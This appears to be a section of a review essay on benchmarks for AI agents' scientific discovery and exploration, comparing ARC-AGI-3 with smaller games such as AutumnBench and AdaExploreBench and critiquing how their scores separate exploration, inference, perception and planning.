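Predicting new results is a third way to show knowledge, and it has a similar weakness. In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes scientific laws, and a program selects the most informative experiments. One task was to find how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. After 15 experiments, the system's law for one reaction was the true law multiplied by three factors that didn't belong. Its prediction error was 0.033, below the passing limit of 0.05, although a judge comparing the formulas would have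 rejected it.

Murphy deliberately scores predictions, because different mechanisms can predict nearly the same results. This is reasonable in real science, where nobody knows the true law. But a benchmark's designer does know it, so not comparing the model's proposed law with it loses information.

An agent can also write down the rules it infers while playing. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each ARC-AGI-3 game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%, counting the better of two attempts at any game that first scored below 80. The public games are also easier than the private ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote out game mechanics as logical rules without such a system. Comparing these programs and notes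 with the game's code would show how many of the rules an agent had found, and when.

### Separating exploration, inference, planning and perception

An agent may score low in a large environment because it tried the wrong things, misread the results, forgot them, or failed to turn a correct rule into a plan. The two memory setups on ARC-AGI-3 isolate forgetting fairly well, but they don't separate the other causes from each other or from trouble reading the picture.

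Researchers disagree about how much perception matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation's own paper argues that perception isn't the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with software built by researchers at Duke University. But that software let the model run Python code on its record of the game. The model may have used the code for some of the perception, so the result doesn't show whether perception limits scores.

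AutumnBench separates exploration from reward. The player first explores a world without a goal, then faces one of three tasks: predicting hidden parts of a picture, noticing when a rule changes, or reaching a target arrangement. Since the player gets no reward while exploring, its actions should mostly reflect the information it is trying to gather.

These recordings suggest that people experiment more systematically than the models. People reset the world more often than the average model in 33 of the 43 environments, while Claude Sonnet 4 never used the reset in 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as you would to check the effect of one change. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models.

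The study's comparison of resets and waiting is less convincing. It reports that each made up 12.5% of people's actions, but that the two combined made up less than 7% of every model's. This measure counts distinct actions, so ten resets count once, while clicks on ten different cells count as ten. A model could have a low share of resets and waiting just because it clicked on many different cells.

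Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that resets improve performance. One could test this by giving a model a recording of a successful person's exploration before it takes the same test. If its score rose to the human level, poor exploration would explain the gap, but if it stayed low, the model would be failing to interpret good evidence. In WILT, Banatt and colleagues similarly gave one model the tests that another had chosen.

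AdaExploreBench comes close to this experiment. By default, it hides the given cases once the agent has responded to them, so the agent can learn the rule only from its own queries. Leaving the old cases visible raised response scores by 9.4 points on average. AdaExploreBench concludes that models use evidence better than they collect it. That may be right, but the agents had the visible cases in addition to their own queries, so they also had more evidence. Replacing an agent's queries with the same number of well-chosen ones would be a fairer test.

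The number of queries alone didn't explain much of the difference in models' success. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most successful but made only 88 distinct queries per episode, compared with about 113 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 99 for GPT-6 Sol.

### Small games or large ones

Small games are useful mainly because researchers can examine every decision. They know the rule, can compute the answer to any test, and can tell whether a test could have shown the player's current guess to be wrong. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody can list all the rules a player might reasonably consider, so there is no obvious way to calculate how much information a key press provides.

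*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections to using games. Models may already know a game's strategy from training, and games test reasoning together with spatial skill and the ability to handle long records. The paper instead uses 96 hidden systems, including logic circuits, ciphers and moving objects. A model chooses inputs and sees the outputs for a fixed number of turns, then predicts the outputs for new inputs. In the physics tasks, it chooses a time and learns each object's position at that time. The best-performing model, o3, averaged more than 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones.

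Large environments make it harder to succeed by luck. In the number game, a model can guess the rule correctly before testing anything. Under the foundation's standard for ARC-AGI-3, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some easy opening levels. The player also has to work out what is worth testing, which makes the task closer to research, where finding the right question can be the hardest part. A model in the number game knows there is one rule about three numbers, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover which objects matter and what its goal is.

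The argument that large environments resist memorisation is weaker, because resistance depends on keeping the test material new and private, which designers can do in an environment of any size. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs that earlier ARC-AGI puzzles had entered training data. Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore keeps 110 games private and makes them different from the 25 public ones.

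Small games are also cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra's standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. At that price, few researchers can afford to repeat a run often enough to measure how much luck affects the score, or to vary one condition at a time, as the prompt experiments in the number game did.

A model that finishes unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people must be able to explore, infer, remember and plan well enough for those games. A low score gives little indication of which ability is missing, but a small game can help identify it. The small-game studies described earlier used older models, so they can't show whether a model that masters ARC-AGI-3 still prefers tests that confirm its guess.
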